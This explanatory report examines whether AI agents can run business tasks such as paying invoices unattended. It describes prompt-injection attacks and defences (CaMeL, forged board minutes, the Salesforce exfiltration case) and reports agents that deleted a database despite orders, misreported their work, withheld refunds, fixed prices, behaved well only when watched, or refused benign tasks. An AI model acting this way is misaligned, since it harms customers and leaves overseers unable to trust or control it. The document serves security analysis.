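| Untrustworthy inputs | Pay from its own orders and delivery records, without reading invoices | Handle electricity bills, price changes and anything else without an order |
| Access to sensitive systems | Let the agent extract figures from invoices, and have ordinary software match and pay them | Look into mismatches, such as a part delivery |
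| Changing state | Let the agent draft payments, and have a person release them | Pay anyone unattended |

As a milder way to remove untrustworthy inputs, Meta suggests letting an email agent read messages only from trustworthy senders. This would be risky for the wholesaler, because the carton firm is a known supplier and a thief who broke into its mailbox would look like a trustworthy sender.

An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

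Meta's diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels any two of the properties together "Safe". Meta is more cautious in its text, where it presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection. It also says that following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive permissions, so an agent that follows it could still misread a bill.

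### Fewer permissions and firm caps

Least privilege is the simplest built-in limit. The wholesaler's agent needs to read the mailbox, the purchase orders and the suppliers' account numbers, and to schedule payments. It doesn't need to edit account numbers, add suppliers or delete logs. If the accounting software withholds those permissions, it will reject the change that the carton forger wants. The wholesaler loses little, because suppliers rarely change banks.

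Spending caps are harder to set well. Suppose the 600 monthly invoices average £1,000 each. The agent pays out about £29,000 on a typical working day, but perhaps twice that at the end of the month. A daily cap has to allow for the busiest legitimate day, so it might be £60,000, and a thief could take all of that. Limiting each payment to £5,000 wouldn't prevent the theft, because the thief could split the money into a dozen payments.

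The payment software could apply a narrower, more effective cap by limiting each supplier's payments to the value of the goods the warehouse has recorded from it. A firm that delivered nothing would then receive no payment, however persuasive its invoice. Bills for electricity or legal advice would need another rule, since the warehouse has no delivery to record.

Some companies also run agents in a sandbox. According to the security company Sophos, the AI agent OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate container, which limits the files and programs a manipulated agent can reach. Users have to turn this on themselves, and OpenClaw's documentation says it is "not a perfect security boundary". Sophos also describes nono, a tool that uses the operating system to block sensitive files and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory. These protections matter most for agents that run code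 and do less for an accounts agent, because the most dangerous thing an accounts agent can reach is the payment system it is supposed to use.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Permissions and caps don't change the agent itself, which still reads outside text and the owner's instructions in the same prompt. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. A "privileged" model takes the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

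The wholesaler's version might work like this:

1. The owner asks the privileged model to process the latest invoice.
2. The privileged model requests the invoice. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1, without showing the privileged model what it contains.
3. The privileged model asks for the total in $VAR1. The controller gives the invoice to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
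4. The privileged model tells the controller to compare $VAR2 with the purchase order and to pay if they agree.

The privileged model receives only the names of the variables. The passage about a new bank account may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for changing account details. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "reminder" or "other". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

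Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes software harder to write, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

The pattern also had a flaw that Willison hadn't noticed. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed it out two years later, in a paper he discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant still carries out the steps the user wanted, but it sends the document to the attacker.

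### Checking where each value came from

The DeepMind researchers' answer was a system called CaMeL, which also keeps track of where data came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any outside content. A plan for the wholesaler might look like this, in simplified form:

```
invoice  = read_next_invoice()
supplier = ask_quarantined_model("Who sent this?", invoice)
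total    = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
order    = find_order(supplier)
account  = look_up_account(supplier)
if total == order.total:
    schedule_payment(account, total)
```

A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from a value inherits its tags. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. In Willison's example, the system may send an email to a known, trusted address without the user's approval, but can ask for approval if the address is unfamiliar.

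The carton forger now faces two obstacles. The plan has no step for changing a bank account, and text in an invoice can't add one. If the owner had asked the agent to keep suppliers' details up to date, the plan would include that step, but the new account number would carry a tag showing that it came from an email. A policy could then block the change or refer it to a clerk.

The total comes from the invoice too, so a rule against using any outside value would block every payment. Whoever writes the policy has to decide that an invoice may determine how much the wholesaler pays, within limits, but not which account number the payment uses.

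### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work agents still complete under CaMeL. The researchers adapted AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office software, banking, Slack and travel booking, so that a coordinating agent divided each task among several specialised agents. They ran the tasks without CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent, and with multi-CaMeL, their extension that also controls what the agents pass to each other.

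| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The researchers then ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. On average, the attacker achieved their goal in 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL.

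Stronger models generally lost less performance under CaMeL. Claude Fable 5's result is hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no injected instructions, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. In a second benchmark, on industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost only about five points under CaMeL.

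GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL lowered its score by 13 points without preventing any attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because stronger attacks adapted to their target might still succeed. CaMeL's restriction on adding steps doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it should be most useful against untested attacks.

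The completion figures may overstate how many tasks agents would complete with CaMeL in practice. The researchers did not turn on any policies about data, so they tested only whether outside text could change the agents' plans. Real policies would block some additional actions or refer them to a person. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL.

*SecureClaw* (2026), from a competing team, reported a worse result for CaMeL. It adapted CaMeL's published code to the original AgentDojo and found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the team's own system completed 59. Each team has a reason to prefer its own design, and CaMeL's results clearly depend a great deal on the model and the set-up.

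Most of the failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues occurred because CaMeL has to plan before it sees any data, and an agent sometimes learns that it needs another step only after reading something. Suppose the carton firm writes that it has combined two orders on one invoice. An ordinary agent could look for the second order, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its plan allowed for it.

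A fixed plan protects against manipulation, but it can also make some accidental errors harder to catch. In several trials, an agent couldn't find data for the requested date or machine and returned similar data instead, and the program continued as if the data were correct. The wholesaler's agent might use June's delivery record for July's invoice in the same way.

### When agents work together or use a screen

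Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent individually isn't enough to make a group of agents safe. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of some applications over Slack. Every agent ran CaMeL. The coordinator followed its plan, but it pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, obeyed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

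The wholesaler would have this problem if one agent read invoices and another paid them. Multi-CaMeL prevents it by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping anything a tool has returned out of the instructions.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried CaMeL on agents that operate a computer through its screen, as Microsoft's Payables Agent does. The planner has no access to the screen, so its plans had to be far longer to cover whatever might appear there. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

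The system reportedly kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, it completed 28% of the same 109 tasks. The first-attempt rate is more relevant to tasks like payments, because a company can't make a payment five times and keep the correct one, as it could when formatting a document.

Policies are also harder to write for agents that operate a screen. A tool called "schedule_payment" has an obvious meaning, but a click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues exploited this by putting a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's plan included dismissing cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They call this "branch steering", because false information leads the agent down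 a path that its plan already allows. They tried checking the agent's observations against the page's code and with a second model, but attacks still got through.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, with the aim of checking a plan before it runs. For example, a rule might forbid any payment that hasn't first been matched with an order. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can still label a value as trusted when outside data influenced it through a choice between two branches of the program.

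### False data and an expired address

Even a perfect interpreter could track only where a value came from, and a value from an approved source can be false. The wholesaler can require that account numbers come from its own supplier records, but someone had to enter those numbers, probably from a letter or an email. If a forger deceived the clerk who set up the carton firm's account, CaMeL would send every payment to the forger without detecting the fraud.

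False amounts can get through as well. Suppose the policy lets the agent pay electricity bills of up to £2,000 without an order. A planted passage could make the quarantined model return £1,990 for a bill of £700. The money would go to the real electricity company, so a thief would gain nothing, but a dishonest supplier paid under a similar rule could overcharge this way every month.

Approved destinations can also change owners, as one of Salesforce's did in 2025. The company's Agentforce platform lets businesses run AI agents on their customer records, some of which come from web forms that anyone can fill in. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, researchers at Noma Security put instructions for the agent in such a form. When an employee asked the agent to process the entry, the instructions were to collect other customers' email addresses and add them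 to a web request.

The request was for an image. To guard against this, Salesforce allowed its pages to load images only from approved sites, but the list still included my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. Willison (2025) explains that the researchers registered it, creating what Noma, quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben, called "a trusted exfiltration channel".

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing trusted addresses more strictly for its agents on 8 September, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce also recovered the domain. Researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration, and SecurityWeek describes no theft by criminals.

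The case weakens the view that limits can replace vigilance. Salesforce had restricted where the agent could send data, which is the usual remedy for the lethal trifecta, and the software enforced the list of permitted destinations exactly as written, but the list was out of date. The wholesaler's confirmed bank accounts could also go out of date if a supplier closed down or a thief took over its account, so somebody would have to check them periodically.

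### Who writes the rules

Limits therefore move much of the human work instead of removing it. Somebody at the wholesaler has to choose the caps, confirm the accounts and decide which values may come from an invoice. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain security policies, and that frequent approval requests could wear them down. Willison is "deeply nervous" about asking ordinary users to think about such policies. He has worked in application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully understood the permission system in Amazon's cloud.

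Writing a rule has advantages over approving 600 payments one by one. The person writing it can spend an afternoon on it, test it on last year's invoices and ask a colleague to look for gaps, all without a forger waiting for an answer. But carelessness can do more damage in a rule than in a single approval, because the rule affects every payment until somebody notices the mistake.

The limits also create exceptions for people to handle. If the wholesaler's invoices were as difficult as the tasks in the multi-agent benchmark, GPT-5.5 would fail on about 80 of the 600 without CaMeL and about 160 with it. At five minutes each, the extra 80 would take a clerk nearly seven hours a month. That is a modest amount of work when the whole job used to take 50 hours, but only if the agent reports its failures, because the clerk would not see an invoice that the agent paid wrongly without detecting the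 error.

Defenders of strict limits don't see the loss of flexibility as a defect. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper discussed in Willison (2025), eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere propose designs that they say deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A wholesaler can probably accept that, since it wants its invoices paid and doesn't need a general-purpose assistant.

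Defenders also expect the restrictions to become less of a burden. Peters-Gill and colleagues think more capable models cope better with them, and their results broadly support this. Willison hopes somebody will combine CaMeL with well-chosen default policies and a clear interface, so that customers have fewer policies to write. A vendor could reasonably supply a default that blocks payments to new accounts, but it couldn't know which of the wholesaler's suppliers send bills without orders.

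For now, Meta prefers ordinary software restrictions and human approval, though it is researching whether other AI systems could do some of the approving. It admits that its rule fits badly with background processes in which human approval is "disruptive or ineffective", which describes most of the work companies want an unsupervised agent to do.

Foerster and colleagues suggest that a person's time is better spent reviewing the agent's plan. CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance, so someone can inspect or approve it before the agent reads anything from outside, when a forged invoice can't yet have influenced what the person sees. If an exception comes up later, such as a new account number for the carton firm, the clerk will still have to check it by phone.

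## What happened when agents ran businesses unattended

Very few companies have tried to let an AI agent run a business alone. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic and Andon Labs, which have put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. Even in these businesses, people carried the goods, employed the staff and stepped in when the agent had problems.

### Project Vend: a shop in Anthropic's office

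For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was given some money and told to make a profit. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long to fit in its prompt. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real messages, so no outside supplier could overcharge Claudius or send it a forged invoice.

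The shop lost money anyway. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. At the wholesaler, inventing a payment account would be much more serious than mispricing a product.

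Claudius also lost money by giving in to customers. Anthropic's employees began trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused to supply sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but employees easily talked it into discounts. It handed out discount codes, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

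These customers got what they wanted by asking, without hiding any instructions. The shop's losses therefore came from both the agent's ordinary incompetence and deliberate pressure from customers, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two in its account. The customers, an office full of AI researchers, were also unusually difficult.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with "Sarah", a non-existent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode, and a company planning safeguards would probably not have anticipated it.

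Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. But it thought better tools, clearer instructions and more capable models could fix many of the failures, and it later tried all three.

### Project Vend with newer models

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. The business also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

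Weeks in which the business lost money became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash's management.

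Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. The Five Eyes agencies' guidance proposes that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. That proposal calls for caution, because a second copy of the same model may simply approve the first one's decisions.

The agents still made some alarming decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a colleague called Mihir had won a vote. Claudius announced him as the company's new chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

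The better results don't show that an agent can run a shop without approval. Anthropic withheld access to any payment interface so that Claudius would always check with a person before making a purchase, its most consequential routine action. The company also says the agents needed "a great deal of human support" in general.

It is also hard to tell which change helped most, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the trial. Anthropic admits that its employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals.

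### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

Anthropic then had reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom test the set-ups from both phases. Claudius ran a large kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000, according to Futurism. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish.

Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recounts how reporters talked an AI agent running a vending machine into giving away its entire stock, which bankrupted the business. Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, didn't solve the problem. A reporter produced forged company papers, including minutes of a board meeting that never happened, in which the board suspended Cash's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The agents eventually accepted the papers and made the goods free again.

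Cash was supposed to be a check on Claudius, but it was no better at telling whether the board minutes were real. A human manager could have called a board member to ask. The agents had no equivalent to this kind of independent check, which would also expose the carton forger.

The reporters were trying to break the machine, so their success doesn't indicate how often ordinary customers would cheat it. It does show that a good record with honest customers would have been poor evidence that Claudius could withstand a serious attempt at manipulation. The damage stayed small mainly because Claudius had little to lose. If it had controlled the *Journal*'s own bank account, the newspaper could have lost far more than a bottle of wine.

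### Andon Market: the shop in San Francisco

Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, had far more money and responsibility than Claudius. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It was given $100,000 to open the shop and make a profit. Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease themselves.

The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Luna handles its banking, email, bookkeeping, security cameras, purchasing, prices and staff rota. Luna also designed the brand, commissioned a mural and hired the employees, who unlock the door, stock the shelves and watch for shoplifters.

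Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop had lost $13,000 by late April, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). By mid-September, a little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. The shop had brought in about $20,000 in revenue, and the AI alone had cost about the same, according to etailment.

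The shop probably lost more than the drop in its account balance. If the balance fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, the shop spent about $60,000 from that account. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, so five months would come to $37,500. Rent and the $20,000 for AI would leave only $2,500 for stock, decoration and wages. At $22 an hour, the lowest rate that the *New York Times* found Luna paying, $2,500 would pay one full-time worker for less than three weeks. Some of the costs must therefore have come out of another account.

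If Andon Labs pays the AI bill separately, the loss is closer to $60,000. That might explain why Entrepreneur described the shop as "down $62,000" a month earlier, though someone may have mistaken the money the shop had left for its loss.

Luna's decisions about stock and prices seem to have hurt sales. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25. A reporter from the local news site SFGate compared the stock to joke Christmas presents and found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Customers also had to order from Luna by telephone, even with an employee at the counter. When the reporter asked for an Olipop, a soft drink, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

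But not all of the loss is Luna's fault. Revenue was $20,000 over five months, or $4,000 a month, which is less than the rent, and Luna didn't choose the rent. Many new shops lose money under human managers too, and nobody ran a similar shop nearby with a person in charge, so it is unclear how much better a human would have done.

### Managing the shop's staff

Luna's record as a manager is more informative, because its mistakes there don't depend on how many customers walk in. It approved every request for time off, including late ones that left nobody to open the shop. It offered to send an employee an advance on her wages through the payment service Venmo, although it had no account. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. A year earlier, Claudius, which ran on an older model, also agreed to requests too easily and promised things it couldn't do.

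Luna needed a lot of help with one difficult decision, the company's first dismissal. One worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but had lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out, according to Stan.

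People prompted this decision, checked it and acted on it, so calling it autonomous would be misleading. Lukas Petersson, the co-founder, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. This is only his guess, but it is one of the few comparisons with a human manager in any of these trials.

etailment reports that Andon Labs has also intervened several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the staff watched for problems. Andon Labs researchers evaluate Luna's messages to the staff. This oversight is hard to reconcile with a statement in Luna's name, preserved in *On Running a Real Business*, that if the shop fails, the failure is Luna's and "not a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain".

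The shop's employees also supervise Luna in ways that wouldn't appear in a log of approvals. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. Carson sometimes ignores instructions to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot. His colleague Kaia Rivera said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation".

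Both employees also praised Luna. Carson called it a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off. But if two shop workers have to notice and correct their manager's mistakes, the business is saving less on management than it appears to. An accounts agent might get similar help without its owner realising it, for example if suppliers usually phone to point out its errors, but someone who sent it a forged invoice would not report the error.

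Petersson said the experiment proves that businesses shouldn't give AI full control, according to Entrepreneur. But in September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform it describes as an agent designed to run any company "fully autonomously". Andon Labs is offering Pion as a research preview with a waiting list.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers without human help (Fortune, 2026).

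Mona was less successful at ordering food. In the first week of stocking the café, it bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff explained this, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026) quotes these examples from Andon Labs' own account, which also describes a "Hall of Shame" shelf the baristas built to display Mona's strangest purchases.

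By November 2026 the café still wasn't making a profit. On most days it recorded fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

A cheaper model could reduce that cost, and a busier café could spread it over more sales. But the expense undermines the assumption that an agent costs almost nothing to run once it has replaced a manager. An agent that monitors cameras, messages and stock all day incurs model charges even when the café sells nothing.

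### Vending-Bench 2: a simulated year

If a single shop does badly, we can't tell whether the manager or the location was at fault. In simulation, Andon Labs can run the same business many times. Its test, Vending-Bench 2, has an agent run a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, orders, prices and daily fees. It also has to deal with some adversarial suppliers, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

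TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives results for three of the strongest models of early 2026. The table compares these results with Andon Labs' estimate for a good human strategy.

| Who ran the machine | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
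| Good human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 | 100% |

Andon Labs thinks a strong strategy could earn $63,000. That figure isn't the average result of people who took the test, and an ordinary manager might earn far less.

Newer models have not always performed better. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (Andon Labs, May 2026) ranked that model well below both its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5. A company that upgraded its agent's model without testing the new one on the company's own work could therefore end up with a worse agent.

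The average also doesn't show how much the runs differ. Five runs that each end with $8,000 produce the same score as four that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing. An investor with shares in all five businesses might not care about the difference, but a wholesaler with only one business would care a great deal about the chance of bankruptcy.

### How the simulated agents made their money

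An agent's bank balance doesn't measure how it treated other people. In one run, a customer asked Claude Opus 4.6 to refund an expired Snickers bar. Claude agreed but never paid, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In a version of the test where several agents compete, it also agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water, as TechRadar reports.

Later models made similar deals. In a simulated competition that Andon Labs reported in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began coordinating their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable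 with the ones in the table because these agents were competing for customers.

The agents behaved this way partly because their instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance, which a real employer would seldom say. They may also have treated the simulation as a game in which nobody could get hurt. Still, businesses do give their staff profit targets, and a company that judged an agent only by its results might not discover the unpaid refunds or the price-fixing until a customer or regulator complained.

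Better-behaved models may score lower. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.6 and later Claude models but was much less successful. Petersson has also said that more ruthless models made more profit in tests. But this doesn't always hold, since GPT-5.5 easily beat Opus 4.8 and reportedly behaved much better than Opus 4.7.

Andon Labs also described Opus 4.8 as "scared of getting caught". If the model behaved well only because it expected someone to check, the test would be a poor guide to how it would behave unsupervised.

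The agents running real businesses, Claudius and Luna, were too generous, while those in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation cheated a customer and colluded with rivals. The models and the instructions both differed, so it is hard to say which mattered more. A company that tells an overly generous agent to take profit more seriously might cause it to cheat or collude instead.

### Freelance projects and long tasks

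Running a shop is an unusual job for an agent because much of the work is physical. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests work that people can deliver as computer files. It consists of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators compare the two results to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's.

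The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out, the best agent, Manus, achieved 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Several generations of models have appeared since, so this result from late 2025 probably understates what agents can do now.

The projects also differ from back-office work. Many require a polished drawing or animation, which is harder in some ways than reading an invoice. But the index has an advantage over the shop trials because it compares each result with what a paid human delivered.

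More recently, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its own agents completed successfully had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. The figure is self-reported, and it concerns AI research, so it can't be applied directly to purchasing or payments.

It also covers only the tasks that succeeded. If agents completed 80% of the tasks but needed help with more than half of those, they would have finished fewer than 40% of all tasks alone. Some interventions may have been brief, and an agent that needs five minutes of attention in eight hours could still save a lot of work. But someone has to be available for all eight hours and notice when the agent needs help.

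### Agents that exceeded their authority

Some agents have gone beyond what their users allowed without any attacker steering them. In July 2025 a programming agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer had told it to make no changes, but no built-in limit stopped it. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data. Replit responded by separating its customers' live databases from the ones its agent uses for development. Another case, in 2026, involved unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. These incidents don't show how often agents exceed their authority, because nobody counts the days without one.

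## Whether errors disappear as models improve

Advocates of unsupervised agents expect better models to make fewer mistakes. Claudius lost money less often after Anthropic gave it a newer model and better tools. But an agent can fail at any step, so longer jobs require a lower error rate per step.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and all n steps have to be right, it completes the task with probability p to the power n. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and improving to 99.9% per step raises that to about 90%.

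The wholesaler's invoices take only six steps each. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent would still make a mistake on about 35 of the 600 monthly invoices, and at 99.9% on about four.

By the same formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing one of about 690. A model that looks only slightly better on single steps may therefore be able to do jobs ten times as long.

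The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that an error at one step doesn't affect the others, and that the agent never corrects itself. These assumptions don't hold for real agents. If the wholesaler's agent misreads a supplier's name, it will probably look up the wrong order and the wrong account as well. But if it finds no matching order, it may reopen the PDF and notice its mistake.

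Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, which makes software for connecting programs to each other. They gave 19 models small jobs in simulated computer systems, such as renewing an expired login or retrieving every page of a list, and then chained up to 20 jobs together. The models completed about 93% of the single jobs. If failures were independent, the models should have completed 41.4% of the 20-job chains, but they completed 74.4%.

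Part of this gap may come from the grading. A chain's grade depended on its last job and on the earlier jobs that later ones needed, so a run could pass despite some errors. The researchers also suggest that a model that handles the early jobs in a system tends to handle the later ones. They don't separate the two effects, so the formula's error may be smaller than the gap. The 74.4% figure excludes some chains that no model completed, perhaps because the instructions omitted something the grader checked. Including them lowers the figure to 60.9%.

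In 219 failures on the 20-job chains, the agents asked for clarification or reported that they were stuck only seven times. In almost all the others, they submitted an answer as if they had finished. This is worrying for unsupervised work, because anyone who waited for an agent to ask for help would have missed nearly every failure.

### Twenty edits to the same document

Some errors stay in a file and affect whoever uses it next. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage builds up when nobody checks a document between edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covered 19 models and 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, film subtitles and Python programs.

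The researchers used edits that a second edit can reverse, so they could grade thousands of them without needing a correct answer for each one. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference in content is the model's error.

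Each kind of document has its own program that compares the two versions. It treats 200 grams of butter and 0.2 kilograms as the same, but takes off a lot of points if 200 grams has become 800. Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

If every round trip preserved the same share of what was left, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 96.8 after the first one would fall to about 72 after ten. It actually fell to 80.9. The other two leading models also did better than constant compounding predicts:

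| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Constant compounding predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |

The damage slowed but didn't stop. These three models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60.

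The averages make the decline look smoother than it was. Models often completed round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points in a single one. These large failures caused about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs. A company that found the first few edits perfect would therefore have learned little about the next one. The leading models also tended to alter content more than delete it, and a clerk is less likely to notice a wrong figure than a missing row.

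Python was an exception, where 17 of the 19 models preserved the programs almost completely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98 after 20 edits in only 11 of the 52 fields. Good results in programming, where companies use agents most, are therefore weak evidence that agents can reliably edit ledgers or contracts.

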